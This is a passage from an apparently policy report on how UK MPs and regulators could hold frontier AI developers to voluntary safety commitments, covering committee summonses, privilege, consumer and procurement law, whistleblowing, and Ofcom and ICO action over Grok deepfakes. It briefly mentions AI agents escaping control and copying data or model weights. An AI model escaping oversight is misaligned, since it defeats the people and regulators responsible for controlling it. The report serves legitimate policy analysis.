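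4. The House refers the case to the Committee of Privileges, a group of MPs that considers only the matters the House sends it. Its members decide whether the refusal was a contempt and recommend a penalty.
5. The House votes on the recommendation. It can resolve that the person was in contempt and admonish them, which is a formal reprimand.

Steps 3 to 5 need the support of most of the MPs who vote, so a committee cannot punish anyone by itself.

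Committees rarely go beyond the first step. Dr John Benger, then Clerk of the House, its most senior official, said in the Committee of Privileges' *Oral evidence* (2019) that about 3,000 witnesses appear in each parliamentary session. Committees had issued 11 or 12 summonses since 2007, compared with one in the previous 15 years. Benger thought committees had become more assertive and some witnesses had gone from being confused about the rules to openly defying them.

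### Why the old penalties are unusable

In theory, the House of Commons can still fine or imprison people for contempt, but it last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. One of those imprisoned in 1880 had claimed he could influence a committee in return for about £2,000.

Mark Hutton, a Commons clerk who co-edited the latest edition of *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, explained to the Committee of Privileges why neither the power to fine nor the power to imprison would work today. Judges doubted the power to fine as early as the mid-eighteenth century. Imprisonment by a vote of politicians, without a trial, would be very hard to reconcile with the Human Rights Act and the European Convention on Human Rights. The House would also need someone to make the arrest, and Hutton doubted that the police would act on a Speaker's warrant, because they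 work within ordinary statute law.

Benger thought the word "summons" was misleading. It sounds like a court order, he said, but in practice it means that if you don't turn up, "we will publish a criticism of you".

That threat does work on people who need a good reputation. Hutton pointed out that almost everyone summoned had eventually attended, and that some of them had to show a regulator that they were "fit and proper" to run a business. Sir Philip Green at first resisted questions about the pension scheme of BHS, the failed department store chain he had owned, but eventually appeared before the Work and Pensions Committee. Benger credited that inquiry with securing about £350 million for the pensioners. No British regulator decides who is fit to run an AI company, so an AI executive has less to lose than a banker.

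Lawyers would probably still advise an executive to attend. In *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, Jones and Ludlam tell companies that a refusal is far more likely to make headlines than a dull appearance, and that a hearing is a chance to influence policy. Both reasons applied to the AI companies in October.

### Four cases, and what distance changed

In July 2011 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked Rupert Murdoch and his son James to answer questions about phone hacking at the *News of the World*, a newspaper their company owned. Both at first declined the date the committee wanted, so it summoned them on 14 July, and they appeared five days later. Rupert Murdoch was an American citizen who lived abroad, but both men were in London at the time, and their company was trying to repair its reputation in the UK, where it owned several national newspapers. The committee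 could only have repeated its request if they had been in New York.

Dominic Cummings refused to give evidence even though he lived in Britain. He had directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the EU, and the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted his evidence for an inquiry into disinformation. He accused its members of grandstanding and told them, "I'm calling your bluff". The committee summoned him, and then the House ordered him to attend. In June 2018 the House referred the case to the Committee of Privileges, which found him in contempt in March 2019, and on 2 April the House admonished him. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief political adviser, according to the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?*, and he received a pass to the parliamentary estate. In May 2021 he voluntarily gave seven hours of evidence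 to a different committee.

The same inquiry wanted to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), about the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained data on millions of the site's users. Facebook offered his deputies, and its chief technology officer gave evidence in April 2018. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, then warned that MPs would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the UK. That November, MPs and members of eight other countries' parliaments held a joint hearing in London with an empty chair for him. In its final report, the committee accused him of showing contempt towards Parliament, but he had not disobeyed a summons, so the Committee of Privileges had nothing to judge. Zuckerberg did appear before the US Congress and members of the European Parliament in spring 2018. It seems that he would travel for a legislature that could seriously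 affect his business, and that the British committee could not.

The committee had more success with documents. Through a lawsuit against Facebook in California, Six4Three, a small American software company, had obtained internal Facebook emails, which the court sealed. In November 2018 the company's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business, and the committee sent the Serjeant at Arms to his hotel with an order to produce the papers. When Kramer did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment. He then handed over the papers. The committee published about 250 pages on 5 December, including discussions of which companies should keep special access to users' data. Facebook said that Six4Three had selected the emails to give a misleading picture.

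Kramer was an unusual target, since his company had good reason to want the documents published. Eight months after officials warned him of penalties, the House's own clerks described those penalties as theoretical. An AI developer's lawyers would know that, and would tell a visiting executive to decline politely and call them. Still, the committee got Facebook's emails from someone else who held copies. It never got Zuckerberg to appear, since he could stay away without serious consequences.

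### Technology companies since 2025

Some companies still refuse invitations. In January 2025 Ticketmaster declined to discuss its pricing with the Business and Trade Committee, then also chaired by Byrne. According to The Independent's *Ticketmaster refuses invitation to give evidence to Parliament*, the company said it could not answer adequately during the competition regulator's investigation into its sale of Oasis tickets, and offered written evidence instead. Byrne's reply, the Business and Trade Committee's *Dynamic pricing and consumer protection* (2025), acknowledged the concern but repeated the invitation. An AI developer facing a lawsuit or an investigation could plausibly give the same reason.

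Amazon has declined to appear before MPs more than once. Barry Gardiner's *Amazon fails to appear before the Committee* records its absence from an Environmental Audit Committee session on electronic waste in April 2024. *MPs press Amazon and TikTok to send witnesses to online marketplaces hearing* (Ingham, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026, two weeks after the AI hearing, Byrne wrote to both companies about their reluctance to attend a session on online marketplaces the following week. He told them that disregarding parliamentary oversight reflected badly on their willingness to engage with policymakers. Amazon had sent a product safety specialist to an earlier session in June, so it may have been weighing each invitation on its merits. The Russian news site Life.ru, citing Parliament's website, reported in *В британском парламенте начали проверять фиктивные скидки на Black Friday* (roughly,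 "British Parliament begins checking fake Black Friday discounts") that Amazon, TikTok and the retailer John Lewis all refused to attend a hearing on misleading discounts. Byrne said that MPs would use their powers if necessary.

Other companies attend but disclose little. In January 2025 a representative of the online fashion retailer Shein would not answer the Business and Trade Committee's basic questions about its supply chain. Byrne told the witness that this had "bordered on contempt". In March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned social media companies about disinformation. Dunn (2026) reports in *Big Tech is buttering you up* that Meta and X (formerly Twitter) gave evidence by video link, and that only TikTok's lobbyist came in person. The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, said her staff had struggled even to contact X's UK representative, who was on maternity leave.

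The same committee got all four AI companies to attend in October but could not get a shop or a video app to do so in November, though MPs' powers had not changed. The AI companies wanted to shape a possible law, and each knew its rivals would be there.

### Whom a committee could order to attend

Anthropic's witness in October, Lord Booth-Smith, is a member of the House of Lords, and a Commons committee cannot order a peer to attend. Hansard (2002) records the Speaker's ruling in an argument about Lord Birt, a peer advising the government on transport. The Speaker referred MPs to *Erskine May* and described the power to send for witnesses as covering persons "other than Members of either House". A House of Lords standing order (2025) permits any peer invited by a Commons committee to attend "if the Lord thinks fit".

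Booth-Smith's attendance was therefore more voluntary than that of the other three. If the committee wanted him back, he could decline without being in contempt. If he misled the committee, the Commons could not punish him and would have to complain to the Lords. Collins argued in the debate on Cummings that it would be wrong for peers with important positions to use this privilege to avoid a committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Privileges Debate* (2019). His own committee had faced the same problem four months earlier, when Zuckerberg did not attend and Facebook sent Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat peer on its policy staff. There is no sign that either company chose its witness for this reason, and both men did attend. But a committee that expects trouble should ask for a witness it could summon.

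| Person or document | Can a Commons committee issue an order? | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Only while they are in the UK | They can stay away, or leave before the hearing |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who lives in London | Yes | He would face no penalty beyond a reprimand |
| Lord Booth-Smith | No | Peers decide for themselves |
| Another employee in a London office | Yes | The employee may not have made the decision or seen the documents |
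| A former employee living in the UK | Yes | A confidentiality agreement may make them nervous |
| AISI's test results | No, because ministers and their departments are exempt | Only the whole House can demand government papers |

Hassabis is the only one of these chief executives whom a committee could summon on an ordinary working day, because he lives in the UK. Summoning him for that reason would be a little unfair, since his company is the least evasive of the group, and Google might respond by keeping more decisions in California.

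### Unpublished test results

A committee's power to demand "papers" covers a developer's unpublished evaluation results, so it can order anyone in the UK who holds them to hand them over. Google DeepMind is the most promising target, because it does much of its research in London. An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI in London could truthfully reply that the files belong to the American parent company and that the employee has no authority to send them.

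MPs could also seek documents from someone else who has a copy, as the committee did with Facebook's emails. Outside testers hold some results, and Apollo Research, one of the testers Google named for Gemini 2.5 Pro, began in London. A tester that voluntarily gave MPs a client's results would soon lose its clients, but a formal order would let it tell them it had no choice.

AISI holds the results of its own tests. White notes that committees cannot compel the Crown, which includes ministers. The whole House can, by passing a humble address, a motion that asks the monarch to direct ministers to release papers. In November 2018 MPs used one to demand the government's legal advice on Brexit. On 4 December they found ministers in contempt for withholding it, and ministers released it the next day. Ministers obeyed because, unlike companies, they need the confidence of the Commons. MPs could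 use the same motion to demand AISI's findings on a particular model. This might do serious damage, since AISI sees new models only with the developers' consent, and developers would share less if they expected the Commons to vote to publish the results.

Confidential evidence avoids some of this. A witness can ask to speak in private or submit documents in confidence, and the committee decides whether to agree and what to publish. Anyone who leaks the evidence before it is published commits a contempt. On 11 November 2026 the BIST Committee took private evidence from the director of Gordon Brothers, the owner of the discount chain Poundland. It did so because he assured MPs that he was trying to sell the business. When Poundland's management filed for insolvency, the committee asked him to return for a public hearing, gave him two days to reply and said it would later publish the private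 transcript (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). By 3 December the firm was due to face MPs in public, according to International Business Times UK's *Gordon Brothers Called to Public Hearing After Poundland Collapse* (2026).

An AI company will notice that MPs kept the material confidential only while they thought there was still a reason to. That seems the right rule, but a developer's lawyers will want to negotiate before handing anything over, and will probably offer a summary or let a few members read a document without taking copies. Results about biological weapons would need stricter handling than most select committees can offer. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, already works with secret material and might be a better place for them.

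### Protection for witnesses

Parliamentary privilege protects people who give evidence as well as MPs. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, which include evidence to a committee. A former employee can therefore tell a committee something that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal, and the company cannot use those words against them in an English court, whether it sues for breach of contract or defamation. The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 also makes it a crime to punish someone for evidence they have given to a committee. These protections are separate from the employment law on whistleblowing, which a later section covers, and they apply whether or not the witness was an employee.

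Privilege protects the evidence a witness gives to a committee, but not what the witness says elsewhere. If a witness repeats an allegation to a journalist, the company can sue over the repetition. Documents that someone sends to an MP unasked may have no protection until the committee accepts them as evidence.

Article 9 does not bind foreign courts. When Kramer returned home, a judge ordered him to surrender his laptop for examination because he had given sealed documents to MPs. Most frontier developers are American, and Californian courts would decide disputes over employment contracts governed by Californian law. A company might also penalise a former employee without suing, for example by making it harder for them to sell shares. Privilege protected the former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who testified in October from action in English courts over what they said, but it could not protect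 them from financial consequences in California.

A summons can help a willing witness even though nobody can enforce it. Paul Evans, who managed the staff of the Commons committees until 2019, recalls that some witnesses ask for one to protect themselves from legal liability, because they can then show that they spoke under an order (Evans, in *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*). Many confidentiality agreements make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. An American judge might not accept that a British summons with no usable penalty legally requires disclosure, so a former employee should take legal advice before relying on one. Still, a committee loses almost nothing by summoning a willing witness who lives in the UK.

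### False evidence and the oath

Misleading a committee is a contempt of Parliament, even for a witness who attended voluntarily. During its dispute with News International, the Murdochs' British newspaper company, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee named three witnesses it believed had misled it. The Commons referred the allegations to the Committee of Privileges in May 2012. That committee waited for related court cases to finish and concluded in 2016 that two of the three had deliberately misled MPs. The House admonished both that October, more than four years after the referral, a period in which a frontier AI developer may release several generations of models.

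An Act of 1871 also allows committees to make witnesses give evidence on oath, and a witness who then lies can in principle be prosecuted for perjury. Committees rarely use this power. When the Public Accounts Committee made the chief lawyer of HM Revenue and Customs swear an oath in 2011, it drew some attention because witnesses are usually treated more politely.

New York's city council did put representatives of the four AI companies on oath, in the week before the British hearing. As the previous section described, OpenAI's witness promised only not to launch models that the company considered unsafe. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026) reported that, when the council asked about measuring risk, Meta's witness said he did not want to be imprecise, and Google's said that science could not yet put precise probabilities on certain catastrophic risks.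 The oath seems to have made the witnesses more careful but not more forthcoming. Nobody commits perjury by giving an opinion or making a sincere promise that the company later abandons. An oath would be more useful for questions of fact, such as whether a particular test took place before a release and who saw the result.

### The proposal to make refusal a crime

The Commons asked the Committee of Privileges to look at these powers in 2016, and the Cummings case made the question more urgent. In May 2021 the committee published for comment a draft bill that would make disobeying a committee's summons a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of two years. Under its final proposals, published on 16 June 2022, the Speaker would issue the summons, a court would try anyone who ignored it without a reasonable excuse, and the maximum sentence would be six months (Committee of Privileges, *Privileges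 Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*, 2022). The offence would cover people who failed to attend or to produce papers, but not those who attended but gave unsatisfactory answers.

Many critics worried that witnesses would be treated unfairly, because a select committee lacks the safeguards of a court. Its members may have made up their minds, nobody can appeal against its report, and parliamentary privilege stops witnesses from suing MPs for defamation. These problems are more serious when witnesses attend under threat of prison. An article in The Critic also pointed out that the committee had promised reluctant witnesses several chances to change their minds but had not put this in its draft bill. In an October 2021 transcript published by UK Parliament, the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg raised the oddity that the new crime would cover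 failing to attend but not lying to the committee.

Some parliamentarians worried more about involving the courts than about uncooperative witnesses. Benger preferred a specific offence, modelled on the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets the chair of a public inquiry order people to attend on pain of a fine or up to 51 weeks in prison. But he and Hutton warned that a judge would then have to decide whether the committee had kept to its remit and made a reasonable request. For centuries, Parliament has guarded its right to settle such questions itself. Prospect's *Should select committees be able to compel attendance?* argued that the change would also encourage MPs to pursue unpopular individuals when they should be questioning ministers about failures of regulation.

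In response to some of these points, the committee cut the maximum sentence in its draft and asked the Liaison Committee to write a protocol on the treatment of witnesses. It accepted the objection about the courts but argued that legislating was still worthwhile, because the House could either keep powers that nobody could enforce or legislate and accept "a role for the courts". It defended inquiries into private companies by saying that MPs need to find out where policy has failed or where new policy is needed, a reason that applies well to frontier AI. It could also cite legislatures that already have such powers, including those of Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and the devolved ones in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

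I find the committee's case stronger than its critics' on attendance but weaker on fairness, because a protocol is a poor substitute for rules in the bill.

The bill would have given witnesses no right of reply to a critical report, and a company's employee can be treated badly in public for decisions someone else made.

None of this has become law. When Sir Bernard Jenkin presented the final report in the Commons, he said he suspected the government would struggle to find time for the bill (Parallel Parliament's *Committee of Privileges*). The government replied in October 2022, and the inquiry's record ends on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the general election (UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*). Jones and Ludlam note that neither the Conservative government of the time nor the Labour government since has taken the proposals forward. The Committee of Privileges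 cannot revive them by itself, because it can consider only matters that the House refers to it.

Even with the new offence, MPs could not force Altman or Amodei to come to London. The inquiry into the Post Office's wrongful prosecution of its branch managers had statutory powers, but when it wanted to question Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel, in 2024, she was living in Australia and declined. The chair concluded that he had no adequate means of compelling her. The offence would be more useful for obtaining documents. A Google DeepMind manager in London who received an order for a model's test results could no longer ignore it and risk only a reprimand. The manager would have to produce the results or persuade a court that there was a good reason not to.

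## Existing law that could apply to a broken promise

Parliament can do little more than reprimand a person who defies it, but regulators can impose very large fines under existing Acts. None of these Acts mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company that breaks a safety promise could still break one of these Acts in the process, for example by misleading its customers, breaching a government contract or mishandling personal data.

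No British court has decided whether any of these laws applies to a voluntary AI safety commitment. This section is therefore legal argument, except where it describes cases regulators have opened, such as those about the Grok chatbot.

### Consumer law and codes of conduct

The closest match is a rule about codes of conduct in the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008. Under this rule, a trader could mislead consumers by saying it was bound by a code and then breaking a commitment in it. The commitment had to be "firm and capable of being verified" and "not aspirational" (Marson and Ferris, 2020, *Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008*).

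Parliament replaced those regulations with the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose rules on unfair trading took effect on 6 April 2025. The code of conduct rule survives in section 226, in different words. A company now breaks it if:

1. there is a code, meaning an agreement or set of rules for traders who choose to be bound by it;
2. the code contains a requirement that leaves the company no discretion;
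3. it is possible to verify whether the company has complied;
4. the company fails to comply while asserting that it does; and
5. the failure is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken.

The fourth condition has changed the most. It used to be met when a trader indicated that it was bound by the code, and is now met only when the trader claims to be complying with it. A company that signed up in Seoul and has not mentioned the commitments since may be outside the rule.

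The table applies the conditions to two promises. One was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which Mistral AI did not do. The other, in clause VI, was to assign "sufficient resources" to safety, which became an issue in the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team.

| Condition | Publishing a framework by February 2025 | Assigning sufficient resources |
|---|---|---|
| A code | Arguable. The signatories accepted a common text, but could say they never chose to be legally bound | Arguable, for the same reason |
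| No discretion | Met. The text gives a deadline and does not add "as appropriate" | Not met. The company decides what is sufficient |
| Verifiable | Met. Anyone can look for the document | Not met. Outsiders cannot see budgets or staffing |
| Claim to comply | Met only if Mistral has told people that it keeps the commitments | Met only if OpenAI has done so |
| Effect on consumers | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

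The word "voluntary" in the title of the commitments probably does not decide whether they meet the first condition, since every code that fits the definition is voluntary to join. Clause IV, on models that exceed a threshold, is firmer than clause VI but does not meet the verification requirement, because the company measures the risk itself.

The Act is also limited to what companies do, or fail to do, from 6 April 2025. Mistral missed its deadline two months before that, so an enforcer would have to argue that the failure is ongoing or use the old regulations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 days before the Act took effect, but its statement that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments came afterwards, in August 2025.

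### Would a safety pledge change what people buy?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer regulator, gives an example of the rule in its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). A trader's advertising displays the logo of a code on the sustainable use of wood, but the trader's product contains hardwood from endangered rainforests. The trader breaks the law if the code matters enough to change the average consumer's decision, such as whether to buy the product.

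This example helps the case against an AI developer in one respect. People buy sustainable wood to protect forests, not themselves, so a promise can matter legally even if the danger falls on other people. Under the guidance, even clicking through to a website counts as a consumer decision, and an enforcer does not need evidence that real customers were affected. The guidance's list of information likely to matter to consumers includes the extent of a trader's commitments and the results of tests on a product.

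But the average consumer is only "reasonably well informed", and few people who use a chatbot to write a letter have heard of the Seoul commitments. The frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons, which have little to do with how well the chatbot writes, so a missing framework would probably not change the average customer's decision. The argument is stronger against a company that advertises its safety record to the public, as the wood trader did with its logo. Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety, is more exposed to this rule than a rival that rarely mentions the subject.

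The rule also protects only individuals acting mainly outside their business. A bank that buys access to a model would have to rely on separate regulations about misleading marketing to businesses.

### False claims about safety tests

An enforcer would have a better chance against a company that made a false statement about its testing. Section 226 also prohibits false or misleading information about a product or trader, and this prohibition does not depend on a code. Even true information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a misleading way.

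For example, a lawyer could argue that Google's assurance about AISI's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro was true but misleading, because AISI received the model only after its release. Google could answer that it was replying to a journalist, not promoting a product, and that no customer chose Gemini because of AISI's testing. No regulator has accused Google of breaking consumer law over this.

The Act bans 32 practices whatever their effect on consumers, including falsely claiming to have signed a code and falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product. AISI does not approve models, so a developer that advertised one as "AISI-approved" would be making a false claim and committing a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A director who agreed to the claim or allowed it through neglect could also be prosecuted. Breaking the code of conduct rule is not a crime.

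### Who could enforce consumer law

Local trading standards services have a duty to enforce these rules, and the CMA has the power to. The CMA can fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *CMA consumer protection and greenwashing practical guide for brands*. Under a separate part of the 2024 Act, the conduct must also harm consumers' collective interests and have a connection with the UK. An American company that sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Britain should easily meet the UK connection requirement.

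In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to answer customers or process refunds. It is not about the promises of the companies that build AI.

MPs cannot order the CMA to open a case, but a committee chair could ask it in writing whether it considers the Seoul commitments a code of conduct under section 226. If the CMA said no, ministers could no longer suggest that existing law already covers the problem. MPs could also approach Which? or Citizens Advice, which can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers. The CMA must respond within 90 days.

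Under section 242, a secretary of state can add to the list of banned practices by regulations, after a consultation and with the approval of both Houses. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, could use this power to ban companies from telling consumers that they follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments if they have not published a framework. An enforcer would then not have to prove any effect on consumers. The new ban could not carry a criminal penalty, and a company could avoid it by dropping the claim. But Reynolds would not need a new Act, and the committee chaired by Liam Byrne could ask him why he had not used the power.

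### Government contracts

A public body that buys AI can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one by writing it into the contract. For example, it could require a supplier to follow its own published safety framework, to let AISI test each new model before the service switches to it, and to report serious incidents within a fixed time. If the supplier broke the term, the public body could claim damages or, if the breach was serious enough, end the contract. The supplier would not face a fine, and only the parties to the contract could enforce the term.

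The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, governs what public bodies can ask of suppliers. The criteria for choosing a supplier must be proportionate and relate to the subject of the contract, so a department buying a chatbot to draft letters would find it hard to justify marking bidders on their plans for a different, unreleased model. For contracts worth more than £5 million, public bodies must normally set at least three performance indicators and publish an assessment against them each year. One indicator could be early access for AISI to any model used in the service.

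Under the same Act, a public body may exclude a supplier for professional misconduct, which can include a serious breach of ethical or professional standards even if those standards are not mandatory. A minister can also warn the whole public sector about a supplier by putting it on a debarment list. This seems to be the only part of existing law that could easily apply to a breach of a voluntary standard. But the misconduct must cast doubt on the supplier's integrity, and publishing a model card three weeks late is unlikely to do that. The supplier can also defend itself by showing that it has corrected the problem.

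The government's main obstacle would be its need for the technology. Only a few companies make the best models, so a department that carried out a threat to exclude one would have fewer to choose from. Public bodies also often buy models through a cloud provider or reseller, which may not be able to make promises on the developer's behalf. The government's memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't help, because they are not contracts.

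MPs can ask each department in a written question whether its contracts with AI developers contain safety terms. Refusing to answer on grounds of commercial confidentiality would be harder to defend than usual, since the question is about the government's own terms. Ministers also publish a national statement of procurement priorities. Public bodies must have regard to it, and either House can block a new version. The Cabinet Office sets procurement policy and is now responsible for AISI, so it could put early access for AISI into both the statement and its own contracts.

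### Protection for whistleblowers

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, but it does not penalise the wrongdoing itself. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, generally only if they work in Great Britain. For example, it protects a Google DeepMind researcher in London but almost certainly not a colleague doing the same job in California.

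The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several things, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not a breach of a legal obligation, so an AI researcher reporting one would probably have to rely on the danger to health or safety.

That is harder than it sounds, because the danger must exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals read the word the same way for danger, a researcher who believed that a model had a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk that other industries would not accept, might not be protected. A researcher who had seen a model give usable help with a biological weapon would have a stronger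 claim to protection.

It also matters whom the worker tells. The Act makes it fairly easy to go to the employer or to a "prescribed person", a body on an official list that includes the CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, each for its own subject. AISI is not on the list, and no body is listed for the safety of AI models. A worker who goes to AISI or a newspaper must meet stricter conditions, and usually has to show that they told the employer first or had good reason to fear doing so.

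MPs are prescribed persons too, but only for subjects that another body on the list already covers. A researcher who wanted to tell an MP about a dangerous model could argue that the Health and Safety Executive's entry covers dangers to the public from people's work. No tribunal has decided whether training or testing an AI model counts, so the researcher should take advice first. Parliamentary privilege separately protects evidence given to a select committee.

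A worker who is sacked or mistreated for making a protected disclosure can take the employer to an employment tribunal. Compensation has no upper limit, so the sum could be large for staff with valuable shares. Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure has no effect, which matters because former employees described contractual restrictions to the BIST Committee. Ministers could add AISI to the list by order, without a new Act. A later section covers the committees' wider proposals for whistleblowers.

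### Ofcom and the Grok deepfakes

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but the two regulators that acted, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did so under statutes.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, as Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services such as X must assess the risk that users will see illegal content, reassess that risk before significantly changing the service, take steps to prevent such content and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In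 the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the service in the UK.

The duty to reassess risks before a significant change is the nearest thing in British law to clause I of the Seoul text, under which companies promised to assess a model before deploying it. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is arguably such a change. Ofcom has also applied the duty to a new feature, Instagram Instants, which lets users share content that disappears once someone has viewed it. In October 2026 it began investigating whether Meta had adequately assessed the feature's risks before launch. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) stresses that the investigation is not a finding against Meta. The duty covers only illegal content and harm to children, so a developer could comply fully without testing whether its model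 might escape human control.

Many chatbots are outside the Act. Ofcom (2026) said in February that a chatbot is unregulated if it only interacts with one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate the images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that Narayan cited in May are meant to close this gap.

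By mid-October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must send X a provisional decision and consider the reply before making a final one, so any penalty is still some way off. The procedure is fair, but a developer can release several models in nine months.

Ofcom got faster results by negotiating. It reported in its October update that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked the standalone Grok app from generating images of real people in revealing clothing, although Ofcom had no power to investigate those images. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports, however, that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

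In May, X also made a commitment on a different problem, hate and terror content. It promised to review suspected illegal posts reported through its UK tool within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X reports to Ofcom every quarter for a year, and Ofcom checks the figures against its own tests. X met the targets in its first report, though Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively it removes the content. This commitment is voluntary too, but it has numerical targets, a timetable and a regulator that can open a formal case if X stops co-operating. The Seoul commitments have none of these except a deadline for publishing a framework.

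Ofcom can also obtain documents much more easily than a select committee can. On 30 October the High Court dismissed a challenge by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's information demands. According to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the court held that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and judges will review only whether that decision was rational. They will also check that the demand is proportionate, but the company has to provide evidence that it isn't. Ofcom can send a demand to anyone it believes has the information, and it fines companies that ignore one. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering an information demand.

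MPs could ask Ofcom whether it has used this power to obtain a chatbot developer's safety tests. Ofcom could use it only for its work on online safety, and might refuse to discuss a live case. In February it declined to give a "running commentary" on the X investigation. Narayan had used the same phrase a few weeks earlier about AISI's access to models, but Ofcom had a better reason, since it owes the company a fair hearing.

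### The Information Commissioner

Unlike the other routes, data protection law clearly covers how a company builds a model. On 3 February the ICO opened formal investigations into X and xAI. It said it would examine whether they had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently when developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk’s Grok AI over sexualised content*.

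In October 2026 the ICO also announced that ten leading developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, had made or promised changes to how they comply with data protection law (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). The changes followed a call for evidence (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO's Richard Nevinson warned that, for AI agents, "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

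That warning is relevant to the summer's incidents. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must normally tell the ICO within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an escaped agent copied British customers' records, the organisation that held the records would have to report it. The developer's duty is less clear, because the developer might argue that it never decided to collect the data. If the agent took only source code or model weights, data protection law would not require anyone to report the incident. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covered in the next section, would add reporting duties for some other organisations.

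### Which promises the law could reach now

Existing law is better at catching false statements, and harm of a few particular kinds, than at making companies keep their promises.

| What the company does | Law most likely to apply now | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely advertises that AISI has approved its model | Consumer law, as a banned practice | Good |
| Tells customers it keeps the Seoul commitments but has published no framework | Consumer law, under the code of conduct rule | Possible but untested. The effect on customers would be hard to show |
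| Releases a model without assessing its risks | Online safety or data protection law | Partial. Only for illegal content, harm to children or personal data |
| Does not report an agent's escape | Data protection law | Partial. Only if it exposes personal data, and perhaps only for the victim |
| Withholds a new model from AISI | A government contract that requires access | None without such a contract |
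| Deploys a model that exceeds its own risk threshold | None directly. A worker in Britain who reveals it may have protection | Poor |

The last two rows matter most to MPs who worry about severe risks, and existing law offers them almost nothing on either. Consumer law could also backfire in the second row. A company's lawyers could advise it to stop telling customers about the Seoul commitments, which would remove most of the legal risk but leave the public knowing even less about whether the company keeps them.

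## Private members' bills and amendments to government bills

Closing the gaps in existing law would take new legislation. Ministers bring in most legislation, but any other MP or peer can introduce a bill, known as a private member's bill, or try to amend a government bill. These bills and amendments usually need the government's consent to succeed, because the government controls most of the Commons' time and normally most of its votes.

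### How a private member's bill works

Every bill goes through the same stages. The first reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill, and a committee then examines it line by line. The whole House can make further changes at report stage and decides at third reading whether to pass the bill. The other House then repeats the process, the two settle any differences, and the King gives royal assent. A private member's bill that has not completed these stages by the end of the parliamentary session has to start again.

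Members have four main ways to introduce one.

| Route | How it works | Chance of a debate at second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Early in each session, clerks draw the names of 20 MPs | Good for roughly the first seven, whose bills come first on the day they choose |
| Ten minute rule | An MP makes a short speech for the bill, and one opponent may reply | Poor |
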